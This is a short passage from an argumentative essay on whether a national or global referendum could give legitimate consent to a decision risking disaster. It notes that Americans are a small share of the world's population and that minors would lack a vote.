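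A national vote would also leave out most of the people affected. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and even a unanimous vote wouldn't let them consent for anyone else. A global referendum, which Elmore and De Simone have suggested, would be fairer, but many governments wouldn't hold an honest one. Nearly a third of the world's people are under eighteen and would probably have no vote, although they have the most years of life to lose in a disaster.
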